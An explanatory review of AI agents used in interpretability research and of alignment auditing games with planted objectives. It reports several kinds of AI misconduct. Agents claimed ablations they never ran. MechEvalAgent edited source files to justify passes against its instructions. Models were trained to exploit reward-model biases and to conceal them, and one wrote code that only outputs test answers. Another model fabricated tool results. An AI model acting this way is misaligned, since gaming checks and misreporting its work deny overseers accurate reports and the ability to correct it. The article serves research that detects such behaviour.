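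The swap test can help someone choose between several runs of the same agent. On four of the five tasks, clusterings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the experts, though on Pythia there was almost no relationship. But the test doesn't assess the descriptions, so a system could sort the heads correctly and explain all of them wrongly. It also doesn't rule out memorisation, because an agent that remembered the published groups would score well. Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

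### Circuits with known functions

A more direct way to prevent recall is to use circuits that nobody has written about, as Khan, Kohli and colleagues did in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* Their benchmark has 84 small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 163 components in total. Each transformer began as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. A compiler turned the program into a network, and further training made the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in its assigned component, so the program shows what every component does. The researchers left out two IOI tasks because of the risk of memorisation.

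In one example, the network reads a row of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "c, x, a" the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP in the first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks. The agent receives a list of the components and examples of inputs and outputs, and has to work out what the network computes and what each component does.

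Their agent, HyVE, takes one component at a time. It observes the component's activity, proposes a function, and writes code to test the proposal by intervening on the network. If the test refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times in all. It sees the benchmark's five types of role, such as "aggregator", only at the end, and then chooses one for each component. Two language models graded HyVE's descriptions, and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with those of human judges on a sample.

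| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct type of role | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

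The scores in the first row somewhat overstate the agents' ability, because always answering "mapper", the most common role, would be right 44% of the time. Describing individual components is a harder test, and even the best model scored only 0.59.

The last row comes from human ratings of 17 components, which help explain where the agents failed. On these components, the three commercial models nearly always proposed functions that fitted what they had observed, but they had more trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, although almost half its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked. Many of the code failures were ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, which better tools or newer models could reduce. Poorly chosen tests are more worrying because their results can be mistaken for evidence.

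Testing improved the answers. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, the share of tasks explained correctly fell for every model, by 14 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Claude, but by only 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. So experiments can help when the answer key is reliable, although Haklay and colleagues saw no clear benefit when they scored their agent against published accounts.

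However, agents can still make informed guesses about new circuits. On 31 of the tasks, the researchers compared HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, using the same Claude model and no prescribed procedure. Both described 76.7% of the tasks correctly, though HyVE did better on the individual components. Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 tasks. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the other four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network. An agent can evidently describe what a network computes without learning how.

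Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. The circuit had been described in an earlier paper, which shares an author with this study and appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the models behind the agent. Human judges compared the agent's descriptions with roles the researchers had established through their own interventions. Claude got eight components right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had written the best explanations on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as the cause of the answer because the logit lens showed the answer in that component's output.

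One circuit is not enough to rank the models, but Gemini's reversal suggests that success on small artificial networks may not predict success on real ones. The benchmark measures how often agents are right, but it can't show whether people would do better because no human researchers did the same tasks under the same conditions.

### Checking the research behind an explanation

Comparing an agent's answer with a known circuit cannot show whether the agent did the work it reported. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes an agent that reported ablation studies (switching off components) it never ran, and that presented checks as causal evidence although they involved no intervention. Tan gives another example, from a task like IOI, in which an agent's "validation" only looked up whether a component was on a list, so any component on the list would have passed regardless of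 what it did.

MechEvalAgent is an AI system that looks for such problems by inspecting and running the code behind a piece of research. It is built on Claude Code and makes three kinds of check:

- Coherence: do the code and results match the plan, and do they support the conclusions?
- Reproducibility: does the code run, and can a fresh session of the model repeat the work without seeing the report? Numerical results should come within 5% of the originals.
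- Generalizability: does the finding hold for at least one example on another model or new data?

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that applied MechEvalAgent to 30 interpretability projects. Agents had produced 20 of them, half replicating known results and half exploring open questions such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by people. MechEvalAgent assessed each project three times and failed it on a checklist item if any run did.

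More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. These figures make the projects look worse than they were, because a single coding error could count as a failure even if the agent fixed it in its next step. On average, the projects by people passed 78.9% of the items, compared with about 75% for the agents' projects. The gap is small, but the projects were on different topics, and the checklist does not measure whether a finding is original or important. The difference was clearer on the statistical significance item, which 60% of the human projects passed and none of the agents' projects did.

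Some failures were serious. One agent replicating the IOI analysis wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, but its circuit on its own preserved −4.2% of the model's performance, when it should have preserved most of it. The researchers suspect that the agent had memorised the published conclusion. On another task, an agent reported a circuit for recognising unanswerable questions, but removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing randomly chosen components.

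A third agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for its acronym circuit, but it had used only the first 20 examples and did not say so in its report. A repeat run on the full dataset got 0.72, so the shortcut had not improved the agent's result.

Human experts filled in the same checklists, and MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of items. Most items passed, so a lenient evaluator could also have agreed with the experts often. The overlap in failures is more informative. MechEvalAgent caught 67 of the 87 problems that the experts found, and reported 51 that they had missed. It typically took less than half an hour on an agent's project and about an hour on a human one, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours per project.

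The comparison is limited because the experts were three of the paper's own authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. Some disagreements were about what counts as needlessly repeated code. The experts also found 20 problems that the system missed. In one, an agent presented a neuron's effect on a single translation task as its average effect over all the tasks.

Agreement with the experts fell to about 45% on average for versions of the AI reviewer that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. These versions failed too many projects, so lacking access to the experiments does not simply make an AI reviewer more lenient.

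Bai and colleagues found that the full system, by contrast, tended to avoid giving negative feedback and to use any ambiguity in the checklist to award a pass. In early trials it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers restricted its access to files and began tracking every change. Stricter instructions nearly stopped the problem, but the system still occasionally altered code that it was supposed to copy and run unchanged.

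## Models trained to put activations into words

Activation verbalizers describe activations in words, which no person can do, so there are no human experts to benchmark them against. The useful comparisons are with other tools and with a person or AI system that reads only the text the target model was processing.

### Training on questions with known answers

Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of a model that has not been trained to interpret activations, and it recovers very little. LatentQA (2024) instead trains a second model to answer questions about the target's activations. Researchers know the correct answers because the answers come from an instruction in the conversation that produced the activations. In one training example, a user tells the target to include a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks whether it has a thought-provoking idea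 to discuss. The second model receives an activation from this conversation and a question about how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions the paradox.

*Activation Oracles* widened the training to three kinds of task: answering questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the activation. The oracle's prompt contains the layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and a question in ordinary language. The researchers rescale each activation to match the size of the one already at that position, so one oracle can handle activations from different sources.

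All this training is supervised, so someone must supply the right answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that researchers can only train on cases where they already know something about what the activation contains. They usually know what text the model read or what instruction it received, but not what it was planning or had concluded. An oracle therefore has to answer the most important questions by generalising from easier ones.

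These models may not generalise well. An undated forum post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that an oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance, when asked which of two answers the target model was about to give. When the target had to solve arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning, the oracle made up answers.

The question itself can mislead an oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. In one test about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle invented an unrelated explanation about how memorable a brand name was.

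### The two halves of a natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic presented the natural language autoencoder in May 2026. It checks each description against the activation, so it doesn't need known answers. A verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and a reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target model, which stays fixed throughout.

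The researchers insert an activation into a standard prompt in place of one token and ask the verbalizer for four or five short pieces of text about it. The reconstructor is a shortened copy of the target that ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads the verbalizer's description, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

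Plain copies of the target make a poor starting point, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in this form and so writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a supervised warm start. The researchers cut off many texts at random points and recorded the target's activation at the last token of each. For each text, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a summary of the features a language model would probably use to predict what came next. When a history text broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", for example, the summary included the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.

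The summaries are guesses by a model that was given the text but not the activation. The verbalizer learns from them what an explanation should look like, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries also introduce unknown biases.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a higher reward. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation h. If z is one of these descriptions and AR(z) is the reconstruction from it, the reward is

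reward = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

The squared term is the sum of the squared differences between the numbers in the original and those in the reconstruction. Training therefore makes descriptions that lead to better reconstructions more common. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict h from the descriptions. A further penalty discourages large changes in the verbalizer's writing style.

### The fraction of variance explained

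The training loss L is the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖² over many activations. It means little alone, so the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. In a simple example, there are two activations of two numbers each. Both have length 1 because the researchers rescale all activations to that length. Their average is (0.5, 0.5).

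| Original | Reconstruction | Squared error | Squared error of guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| Average | | 0.13 | 0.50 |

The fraction is 1 − 0.13/0.50 = 0.74, so the descriptions remove about three-quarters of the error the reconstructor makes when it has no information about the particular activation.

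Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. The value rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the number of steps adds about the same amount.

The descriptions also became more informative. The researchers built five tests in which they knew what an activation should contain, and ran them on autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Scores improved over training, though some gains were small. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6, for example, rose from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The researchers add that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so they can use the tests to compare autoencoders but not to show that an autoencoder is needed.

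### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The reward does not depend on whether a description is true. Because the two halves are trained together, they could develop a private code, such as using "harvest" for texts about tax law. The reconstructions would then be excellent even though the descriptions would mislead readers.

The verbalizer could also add conclusions, because it is a full language model. If an activation contained only the idea of a carrot in a poem, the verbalizer might guess that a rabbit was coming. A correct guess would improve the reconstruction, but the description would then include a plan that was not in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying possibility, because nobody can trace a description back to particular parts of the activation.

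Another shortcut is to copy the text that the target was reading. The verbalizers sometimes quote it, but they cannot copy all of it, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that a verbalizer copied more when it received activations from 12 neighbouring tokens at once. Its verbatim quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

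*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a philosophical version of the general objection, that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about it. A good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. Similarly, if someone at a party points out "the man drinking champagne" and his glass actually contains water, the listener will probably still find the right man.

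### Tests for a private code

If the two halves were using a code, rewording the description should destroy it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the fraction of variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow over training. Removing contradictory claims and shortening the description to two or three sentences reduced it more, but both changes also remove information, so it is hard to tell from them whether the halves used a code.

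The warm start seems to be important for keeping the descriptions readable. In some early experiments without one, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expect that enough further training would turn the descriptions into a code even with the warm start, although they have not seen this happen.

Anthropic released its code, along with trained autoencoders for several open models, which has let outsiders run their own tests. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) studied an autoencoder based on Qwen-2.5-7B. The autoencoder's reconstruction score was 0.84, on a different scale where mismatched activations score 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The table shows how much of that score remained after each change to the descriptions.

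| Change to the description | Share of the score kept |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 89% |
| Hiding function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffling all the words | 37% |
| Hiding content words | 4% |

The score therefore depends mostly on ordinary meaning. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, reached a similar conclusion about a released checkpoint, also based on Qwen2.5-7B. When a model outside the pair reworded a description, the reconstruction typically moved only 2% as far as when the description was replaced with one of a different activation. Shuffling the words moved it 15% as far. Denamganaï suggests that the pair may share a convention about word order, but word order also carries meaning in plain English, so the shuffling result is weak evidence of a code.

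However, about 5% of the rewordings moved the reconstruction more than a quarter of the way, even though a language model had judged their meaning unchanged.

Dingeto trained small autoencoders on invented stories whose facts were completely known, and private codes did appear. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, but the reconstruction was very close, at 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" made the reconstruction worse, so the reconstructor was relying on both false words. The reconstructor also relied on a statement that Mia would go on to paint, even though the activation came from a point before the story had mentioned any activity.

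Codes of this kind developed in all five runs with standard training. Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by using a separately trained reconstructor, which relied much less on the false words but still relied on the true ones. The result shows that the standard training method can produce such codes even when the descriptions look like normal English. It does not show that the released autoencoders use them, because the networks tested were tiny and read stories built from templates.

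### Changing a planned rhyme

An intervention can test whether a description matches something the target model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description at the line break, before the model began the second line, mentioned a rabbit several times.

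The researchers edited this description by changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference, Δ, as a direction for steering. They then added it to the target's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

When the strength α was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers.

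The steering succeeded only about 50% of the time, and some of the verses were odd, such as one that compared the man's hunger to "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same method worked consistently in Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may be stronger at another layer or spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may capture only part of it.

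Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the steering might have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered in a random direction.

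This is better evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### False claims in the descriptions

The steering experiments support a few central themes in two descriptions, but much of the surrounding detail can still be invented. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an article for general readers, gives the example of a description of the carrot couplet that wrongly says the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket".

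To study confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each of the verbalizer's claims against the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the verbalizer's writing got worse.

General claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a text about Korean history, for example, the claim that it concerned the records of the Joseon dynasty was more likely to be correct than a named person or a supposed quotation. Most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read for themes and give more weight to details that recur.

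Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to identify which individual claims were false.

Dingeto tested the same idea on the Qwen autoencoder by changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. The true share is probably higher, since when Dingeto knew a topic was in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. A simple classifier reading the activations was also much less accurate on specific facts than on the general subject. Many details therefore seem to be missing from the activation, and the verbalizer fills them in.

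Denamganaï used the reconstructor to turn each candidate description into an activation, then picked the description whose activation was closer to the real one. This method picked the verbalizer's own description over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï then had a language model change a single claim in the verbalizer's description, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The method picked the original over these altered versions only 60.2% of the time. With just 35 conversations, that is not clearly better than guessing.

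This result means that readers can't use the quality of the reconstruction as a reason to believe the word "trademark" in the original description. They can still tell the two versions apart, because they would see the word in the original.

More training of the usual kind is unlikely to solve the problem, but a different reward might help. Bazzani, an Anthropic fellow, and Mossing, who works at Anthropic and helped develop the original method, trained autoencoders for Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.8 compared the descriptions with the text and several possible continuations, and the training rewarded the verbalizer for accurate claims and penalized it for false ones. Adding this reward for 50 steps after 500 steps of normal training substantially improved accuracy.

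Using the same extra reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. One test text announced a Korean language programme's event, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard verbalizer wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola. The version trained with the extra reward from the start described the text as an "academic event or presentation announcement", which is safer but tells the reader much less.

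Dingeto proposes training the target model instead, so that chosen facts are easy to read from its activations. In a version of Pythia-160M trained this way, 44% of the context words that a verbalizer produced were correct, compared with 6% in an ordinary version. The method covers only facts that developers choose in advance. Applying it to a finished model requires further training, and most of the benefit disappeared within a few hundred steps when training continued without the method.

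### What a verbalizer adds to reading the text

All these accuracy checks concern claims about the text that the target was reading. Anyone can verify such claims by reading the text, so nobody needs a verbalizer to make them. A verbalizer would be useful mainly for claims about what the target has inferred, intends or knows. The accuracy reward does not cover these, because Bazzani and Mossing told the judge to ignore claims about the target's inner state. Themes and repeated claims may be more reliable here too, but no one has shown this, and a verbalizer could repeat the same mistake at every token.

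A verbalizer might only be recovering the input text from an activation and then reasoning about that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested this by training a model to reconstruct the input text from an activation, and then answering the questions from the reconstruction. This method did as well as direct verbalization on half of the tasks used to evaluate Patchscopes, and the text could partly explain the results on the rest.

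Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of a student writing in English. It guessed once from the text and once from the verbalizer's descriptions of a few of Qwen's activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

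The descriptions therefore revealed something that Qwen could not state from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. For questions like these, giving the text to a stronger model may work better than reading the weaker model's activations. This is not possible when the target is the strongest model available.

A stronger reader also cannot recover information that is not in the text. Taboo models, which are trained to keep a particular word secret, are a simple example. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the Taboo version and gave the difference to the verbalizer. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. Further reinforcement learning on such differences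 improved the results, including on models not used in the training.

Bazzani and Mossing also studied more deceptive behaviour. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and selected cases where it made up a result and did not admit it. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggests that the model had represented the result as fake. The false-positive rate on honest transcripts was about 1%, but scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use this test to compare verbalizers.

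Verbalizers have been less useful for explaining what caused a behaviour. In another test, researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark to see whether the answer changed. A language model then used the verbalizer's description of the marked token to judge whether the mark had caused the error. Its judgements stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and more elaborate verbalizers did not clearly help.

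This agrees with Karvonen and colleagues, who found that natural language autoencoders were no better than reading the transcript for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the information may not be in the activations. An activation records what happened in one run, and may contain little about what would have happened in another.

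Longer training does not always help. Scores on the book-period test, and on a test of whether the description named a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, rose early and then fell, even as the reconstructions kept improving. Developers who use the fraction of variance explained to decide when to stop training could therefore end up with a less useful verbalizer. Tests closer to actual use are a better guide. Anthropic has also tried its autoencoders on a model with a planted objective and used them to look for signs that Claude recognises when it is being tested.

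### Computing cost

Training requires two full-sized language models in addition to the target. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 H100 processors, or 576 processor-hours. This raised the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. The warm start required additional compute.

Using the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider roughly the practical limit. Using it to monitor everything a model does during training isn't feasible, but sparse autoencoders and simple classifiers might need little enough compute to do this.

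Describing the average of many neighbouring activations takes less compute than describing each one separately. Bazzani and Mossing trained a verbalizer to handle averages of up to 256 tokens. Averaging works better when the information is spread across many tokens. In the Taboo models, the secret word was most visible at the start of the response, so averaging diluted it. Signs of an invented result appeared throughout the false passage, and averaging made them easier to detect until the window became longer than the passage. An investigator who does not know where to look would have to try several window sizes.

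For people with specific questions, an activation oracle may take less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their trained verbalizers into oracles and compared them with oracles that had first learned only to reproduce the text just before an activation. The simpler method took less compute and often did about as well. After a very large amount of training to reproduce text, though, some of these oracles ignored the question and wrote out the preceding text instead.

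## Auditing tests in which an AI must find a planted objective

A model may have an aim that its developers did not intend and do not know about. Auditing games test whether an auditor can find such an aim. One group of researchers trains a model to have a particular objective or behaviour, and an auditor who has not been told what it is tries to find it. The auditor can be a person, a team or an AI agent. Because the first group chose the objective, it can check whether the auditor's answer is right. When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the auditor missed something.

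People can play each auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) adds that human auditors vary in skill, and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. Researchers can instead run an AI agent many times from the same starting point and compare how often it wins with and without a given tool.

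### A model that exploits its reward model

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that scores the language model's responses. The language model learns to write responses that score highly. If the reward model has a flaw, such as scoring long answers too highly, the language model can learn to exploit it instead of giving better answers.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) planted this tendency in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model first learned from texts that included invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford. The paper listed 52 biases that all reward models were said to share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training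 taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

An auditor wins by discovering what connects the model's odd habits, not just by listing them. The connection is that the model has learned that these habits exploit errors in reward models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that played this game found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, since a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

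An auditor's success depends heavily on its access to the model and its data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes in this game depended crucially on access to the training data, where an auditor could find the invented documents. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game, in which models deliberately underperformed on tests of ability. Auditors who could only prompt those models and read their responses could not identify them.

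### The first auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic gave the same game to an AI agent that could talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one example, an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the target recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by talking to the target.

A single agent won 13% of the time in what Anthropic calls realistic conditions. A common problem was that it settled on an early hypothesis and stuck to it. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. This does not require any single agent to have reasoned better. If attempts succeed independently 13% of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is

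1 − (1 − 0.13)⁴ ≈ 43%

The combining process still had to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is useful in itself.

Agents' success with interpretability tools also depended on the tools' training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on texts without those documents. The autoencoder may therefore have worked as an elaborate search engine for the data that revealed the objective. A developer auditing its own model could train an autoencoder on all of the model's data, but the autoencoder may still have no feature for a concept that is rare in the data or that the model pieced together from many documents.

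In a transcript that Anthropic released, an agent took the more direct route of talking to the target and searching the training data, without using any interpretability tools. By turn 30 it suspected a commercial bias from training with a reward model. At turn 126, a search of the data returned over 175 matches for the patterns it had noticed and led it to the invented Oxford study.

The agent then continued for about 650 more turns, and its account of the cause became less accurate. In its final report, it blamed a much wider range of fabricated content, with 95% confidence. One reason was that the target had also behaved oddly when discussing beekeeping and sewing, which the agent thought no study of reward models would cover. A simpler explanation is that the target had carried its habits over to new topics.

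The report also listed 139 behaviours, although the invented paper had described only 52 biases. Bottled water appeared twice, and some entries, such as "Inconsistent self-reporting of supposed biases", were hardly separate behaviours. Someone relying on the report would have had to work out which claims were true.

Anthropic tested a different kind of agent on models with other planted behaviours. This agent held hundreds of probing conversations at once instead of investigating one question in depth. It found seven of ten behaviours by producing many possibly worrying transcripts for people to read, which left much of the judgement to them.

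### Reading the objective from activations

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same target to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. They wanted to know whether an agent could find the objective without seeing the data that produced it. This matters because, as Anthropic points out, the data behind a real problem may be extremely rare, or no particular data may be responsible.

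The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code. The researchers chose it because it did not know about the paper by Marks and colleagues, which reduced the risk that it would recall the answer. It could talk to the target, and in some conditions it could also use the natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder, a search of the training data, or a combination of them. The researchers trained both autoencoders only on general text, without the invented documents.

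Without the training data, agents found the objective 12% to 15% of the time with the natural language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the target to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then read the autoencoder's descriptions of the activations across the response. In some of these descriptions, the habit appeared as an instance of "known reward model biases".

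The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any condition. It revealed features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, but it helped them see what the habits had in common.

When agents could search all the training data, the natural language autoencoder raised their success rate. When they could search only the earlier data, which contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing. Agents with only the earlier data also did better than agents with all of it. The agents seemed to expect misalignment to come from the later stages of training, so those with all the data mostly searched the data from those stages. Those with only the earlier data often searched for "reward model"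 and found the documents almost immediately.

### Two advantages the auditor had

The natural language autoencoder may have succeeded partly because its verbalizer began as a copy of the target, and so had also learned from the invented documents. When the verbalizer mentioned reward-model bias, it may have drawn on what it had learned from them as well as on the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result to mean that training brought out knowledge latent in the target. Descriptions produced this way would be just as useful to an auditor, who can start from a copy of whichever model needs auditing. But the verbalizer's possible use of its own knowledge makes the test weaker evidence that the descriptions reflect what is in the activation.

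The researchers also knew which layer to examine. They trained the autoencoder at a layer just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature for reward-model bias in earlier research on this target. The output of an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through the model often described particular habits but never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have this hint and might have to train autoencoders at several layers, which would multiply the computation required.

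### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 results

A single agent won 13% of the time in 2025, and agents with the natural language autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time in 2026. The two studies used different auditor models and different software to run them, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable. The 2025 agents could also search the training data, which the agents behind the 2026 figures could not access.

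The grading also changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring the 2026 reports on an extended version of the 2025 criteria. The researchers added a clause because they found that the older version gave too little credit to auditors who established the target's awareness from its internals. They adjusted the criteria until the grader's marks agreed with their own on 22 reports, then used the same criteria for all runs. This seems reasonable, but the new clause could raise the scores of agents that read activations, and nobody applied it to the 2025 reports.

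Anthropic used the game both to develop and to test its 2025 agent, so the agent may have been better suited to this game than to others. The 2026 comparison between tools is more reliable because the auditor, target and grading were the same in every condition.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from a single target may depend on how its makers trained it. *AuditBench* addresses this with 56 models, made by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. One model favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy. Another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally. A third, when it can't solve a programming problem, writes code that just outputs the answers needed to pass the tests.

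Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on transcripts of conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. They trained the other half on invented documents that describe it, as Marks and colleagues had done with their model. Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to, using two methods. The milder method used only examples of evasive answers, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

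The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After investigating a model, it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 audits, too many for human auditors to carry out.

In every condition the agent could chat with the target. Three of the additional tools used prompts in unusual ways:

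- Prefilling makes the target continue from opening words that the auditor has written for it.
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion has the target continue a piece of raw text, outside any conversation.

Each of these tools came in two versions. In one, the agent wrote every input itself, and in the other, a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time, ran them all and returned the results. Another tool gave the agent summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program that tests a model in many scenarios. The agent could also use steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens or activation oracles. The table shows the agent's success rate across all 56 models with some of these tools.

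| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, inputs written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, inputs written in batches | 51.6% |
| User sampling, inputs written in batches | 53.2% |
| Text completion, inputs written in batches | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
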